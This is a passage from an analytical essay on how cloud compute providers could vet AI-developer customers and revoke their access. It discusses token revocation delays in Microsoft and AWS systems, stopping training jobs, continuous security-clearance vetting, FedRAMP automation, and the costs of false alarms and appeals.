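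A customer that hides a change of ownership won't send a notice, and its registry entry may stay the same. The yearly review is therefore still necessary, even if the provider watches for changes every day.

A dishonest customer can prepare for a review if it knows the date. Heim and colleagues describe spot checks as randomized inspections, which make preparation harder. But a purely random schedule can leave long gaps. If the provider has a one-in-30 chance of checking a customer each day, checks will be 30 days apart on average, but about one gap in ten will last more than 68 days. The provider can prevent such gaps by setting a maximum interval between checks and choosing each date at random within it.

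### Ending a session

Suppose the provider finds out at 10:05 that an engineer should no longer have access. Disabling her account won't necessarily end the session she started at 10:00.

When she logged in, the identity service gave her software an access token. The server checks the token's signature and expiry time at each request, but it may not check with the identity service that her account still exists. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* gives the default lifetime of such a token as one hour, so she could keep working until 11:00. Wong (2025), a product manager at Microsoft, describes the same delay in Azure DevOps, the company's service for software developers.

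Microsoft tried to reduce the risk by making tokens expire sooner, but found that this made services less reliable and more annoying to use without eliminating it. The software has to fetch new tokens more often, and a thief can still do a lot with a token that lasts only ten minutes.

With continuous access evaluation, the identity service notifies other services when something important changes. If an administrator revokes the engineer's access, the identity service sends a message to the servers she uses. The next time her software presents its token, the server rejects it because of that message, even though the token hasn't expired. Her software then has to request a new token from the identity service, which denies the request.

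Microsoft aims for this to happen almost immediately but warns that the message can take up to 15 minutes. Changes to access policies or group membership can take up to a day. The system doesn't support guest accounts, which is a serious gap if the company has given them to a partner's engineers.

Microsoft lets these tokens last up to 28 hours in return for faster revocation. The longer lifetime makes sense if revocation messages reach every service, but coverage is incomplete. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) says the system became generally available in January 2022. More than four years later, Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) summarized tests by Niklas Karner, a researcher at the German security company ERNW. Only 33 of the 740 tokens he inspected for Microsoft's own services supported continuous evaluation.

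That is about 4 percent of the tokens, but the share of everyday use is probably higher, because the system covers popular services such as Outlook's mail server. A more basic weakness is that the software requesting a token chooses whether to ask for the continuous kind. Servers that support continuous evaluation also accept ordinary tokens, perhaps so that older software keeps working. Ordinary tokens usually last 60 to 90 minutes.

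Other companies can now use a common standard for these messages. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines messages for limiting the access of "human or robotic users", devices and sessions. The OpenID Foundation (2025), a standards body, approved the final version that September. The foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) describes three uses: a revoked session, a changed credential, and a device that no longer meets security requirements. A compute provider would have to add its own signals for a change in a customer's ownership or an undeclared training run.

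Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, handles the problem partly by rechecking permissions at each request. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* describes credentials that last 12 hours by default and can last up to 36. If an administrator removes all permissions from such a credential, further requests fail even before it expires, though the change may take a few minutes to take effect. Sessions for roles, which let several people or programs share one set of permissions, last one hour by default and can last up to 12.

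Shared roles make it harder to remove only one user. According to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, revoking a role's current sessions affects everyone using that role. Shutting out a thief this way can therefore stop other users' scripts too. If the stolen login can still take on the role, the thief can start a new session afterwards, so the administrator has to block that login as well.

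How much these delays matter depends on the kind of harm. In an hour, 758 H100s perform about 10^21 operations, or one ten-thousandth of 10^25, so even 28 extra hours would add little to a long training run. But a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up only 140 gigabytes. A thief could copy it in less than two minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, so a 15-minute delay is far too long to prevent the theft.

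### Ending a job

Disabling the engineer's login may also leave her jobs running. Once the scheduling software has started a training job, she doesn't need to stay connected. The job may use a separate software credential to read data and save results. It can finish normally if that credential remains valid, but if the credential expires, the job may keep running for hours and then crash when it tries to save its work.

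Microsoft's office services have this problem on a small scale. Someone who loses access to a document while editing it with others may be able to keep working until they close it.

To stop the computing, the provider has to cancel the job or shut down the machines. On a managed service, it can first signal the job to save its work. If the customer rents bare machines, the provider may not control the software that saves the work, so it might have to cut the network or the power. It also has to decide whether to keep the data on the disks, since investigators may need it as evidence and an honest customer will want it back. The provider has no control over anything the customer has already downloaded.

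Large training jobs normally save checkpoints, which are copies of the model and the other information needed to resume after a failure. If a job saves one every hour and stops at a random moment, it loses half an hour of work on average. For the imaginary company's 1,000 GPUs, that is 500 GPU-hours, or $1,000 at the assumed price. Leaving the same GPUs idle for a day costs $48,000.

Developers already plan for interruptions because hardware often fails. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that its training job on up to 16,384 H100s stopped 466 times in 54 days, mostly without warning, yet more than 90 percent of that time still went to effective training. A provider can therefore pause a well-designed job briefly without doing much damage. A dispute that keeps the job paused for weeks would do more, especially if the developer is racing a competitor to release a model.

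### From security clearances to continuous vetting

The US government used to reinvestigate people with a Top Secret clearance every five years and people with a Secret clearance every ten. If a problem arose at a random time in a ten-year interval, the next review would be five years away on average.

The Navy gave Aaron Alexis a Secret clearance in 2008. The clearance remained valid after police in Texas arrested him in 2010 for firing a gun through his ceiling. In September 2013, while working as a contractor, he killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard. Reviews of the shooting recommended more continuous checks on clearance holders.

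Under continuous vetting, software repeatedly searches criminal, financial and other records for new information about each person. When it finds something, an analyst must confirm that the record belongs to the right person and is serious enough to investigate. The Defense Department had enrolled its entire cleared workforce, about 3.6 million people, by October 2021. Enrollment replaced the periodic reinvestigation, but people must still update their personal questionnaires every five years.

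The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs the system, has publicized an alert about a clearance holder wanted for attempted murder. That person's next regular review was more than five years away, so automated checks can find a serious problem much earlier. But agencies naturally publicize their successes, and this case doesn't show how many problems the system misses or how many harmless records it flags.

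GAO warned in 2017 that the government lacked a plan for measuring how well continuous evaluation worked. The Defense Department originally planned to have the supporting computer system fully working in 2019, but it was still unfinished in 2024.

The system also finds only what appears in the records it searches. Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman with a Top Secret clearance, shared classified documents online until his arrest in April 2023, about 18 months after the Defense Department had finished enrolling its workforce. The Air Force's inspector general found that people in his unit knew of up to four instances of suspicious behavior, and that some deliberately failed to report all they knew. His misconduct took place on government computers and in an online chat group, and an arrest record could appear only after the leak.

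A provider could make the same mistake. Daily searches of company registries and blacklists would reveal a new owner or sanction, but not what an approved customer was doing with its GPUs.

### From annual assessments to automated evidence

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) lets many federal agencies rely on one security review when deciding whether a cloud service is safe enough to use. In its traditional process, an outside assessor examines the provider before approval and again each year. Between assessments, the provider scans its systems every month for security weaknesses and reports its progress in fixing them.

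FedRAMP already had what it called continuous monitoring, but much of the evidence consisted of long documents and monthly reports. In March 2025, it announced FedRAMP 20x, in which providers produce more of the evidence automatically. The pilot rules called for automated checks at least every seven days for low-risk services and every three days for moderate-risk ones. Providers could check things that software can't read, such as staff procedures, every three months.

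Speed is the closest thing to a measured result. By July 2025, FedRAMP had authorized 114 services that fiscal year, more than twice as many as in all of the previous one. But most of these had gone through the traditional process, which the program had also sped up, so the increase is weak evidence about 20x. It also doesn't measure security, since a program can double its approvals either by working more efficiently or by requiring less of applicants.

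Critics worry that automated evidence comes largely from the provider's own systems, which the provider could set up to test the wrong things. An outside assessor can check the tests only if they understand the systems well enough to see what the tests leave out.

Even accurate tests can miss important facts. In July 2025, the news organization ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems. American "escorts" supervised them, but many lacked the technical skill to judge what the engineers were doing. Microsoft soon announced it would stop using China-based engineers for this work. Scanning the servers every three days might have found outdated software, but it wouldn't have revealed who was maintaining them or from where.

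### Interrupting an honest customer

More frequent checks give a provider more chances to interrupt an honest customer by mistake. With 200 large customers and a monthly test that wrongly flags 1 percent of them, the provider would raise about 24 false alarms a year. If it suspended each flagged customer for a three-day investigation, and each had a cluster like the imaginary company's, the idle machines would cost about $3.5 million a year in rent. Questioning customers while their jobs kept running might take four hours per alarm, or 96 hours a year.

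Automatic expiry can be more dangerous than a false alarm. In 2023, Google Cloud staff left a field blank while setting up a system for UniSuper, an Australian pension fund. The software filled in a one-year term, and in May 2024 it deleted the fund's private cloud without warning. More than 600,000 members had no online access to their accounts for about a week. Backups, including some at another provider, helped the fund recover.

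Under the air-cargo rule, if a screening facility applies for renewal on time, its old approval remains valid until TSA makes a decision. A compute customer could have the same protection, so that it doesn't lose access just because the provider is slow to finish a review.

Customs law also allows appeals, but its timetable would be much too slow for computing. Under the U.S. Code, a company has 90 days to appeal if it loses CTPAT benefits for failing to meet the requirements, and 30 days if CBP suspended it for knowingly giving false information. The government then has up to 180 days to decide. An importer can keep shipping in the meantime, with more inspections, but the imaginary AI company would owe $8.64 million in rent over 180 days even if it couldn't use its GPUs.

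Letting the customer keep computing during a 180-day appeal would also be risky, because 758 H100s could perform about 4.7 × 10^24 operations in that time, nearly half of 10^25. A ten-day appeal would limit this to about 2.6 × 10^23. But 100,000 H100s could perform 3.4 × 10^25 operations in ten days, so for a cluster that size the provider would need to decide within hours or pause the job.

For a training run, the provider could let the computing continue but stop the customer from taking the finished model. It could save checkpoints in storage that the customer can't download from and limit how fast data leaves the cluster. At one megabit a second, copying the 140-gigabyte model would take about 13 days, longer than a ten-day appeal. An honest customer would lose little, because its model would be ready when the appeal ended. If the customer lost the appeal, the provider could delete the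 model.

Letting a job run during an appeal while blocking downloads works only if the customer hasn't already copied a useful version of the model. The provider must also control the network and storage, and the arrangement wouldn't suit a customer that needs to move large amounts of data every day. If the job itself causes harm, such as running a cyberattack, the provider has to stop it immediately. The November 2026 rule restricts access itself, so a data center would probably need BIS's permission to keep a covered customer's job running during an appeal, even if nobody could download the model.

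When the provider has to pause a job, it should save a checkpoint, keep the customer's data and reserve the same machines for a few days. It also needs to test how quickly it can restore access. Microsoft warns that its email service can take 35 to 40 minutes to recognize that an administrator has re-enabled an account. That delay would cost the imaginary company little more than $1,000, but losing its place on a large cluster could delay its work by months.

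Someone other than the staff who ordered the pause should hear the appeal, perhaps an outside expert who has agreed to keep the customer's trade secrets confidential. The customer needs to know which rule it may have broken and what the provider observed. Some evidence may have to stay secret, for example if it came from an intelligence agency, but the expert could examine it on the customer's behalf.

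The provider and customer also need to agree in advance who pays for a mistake. If the customer always pays, the provider has little reason to act quickly or carefully. If the provider always refunds the rent, it has another reason not to look for misuse. A fairer contract might have the provider pay when it ignored evidence or missed the deadline for a decision, and the customer pay when it failed to answer reasonable questions. If a government ordered a pause that proves mistaken, it should cover the cost.
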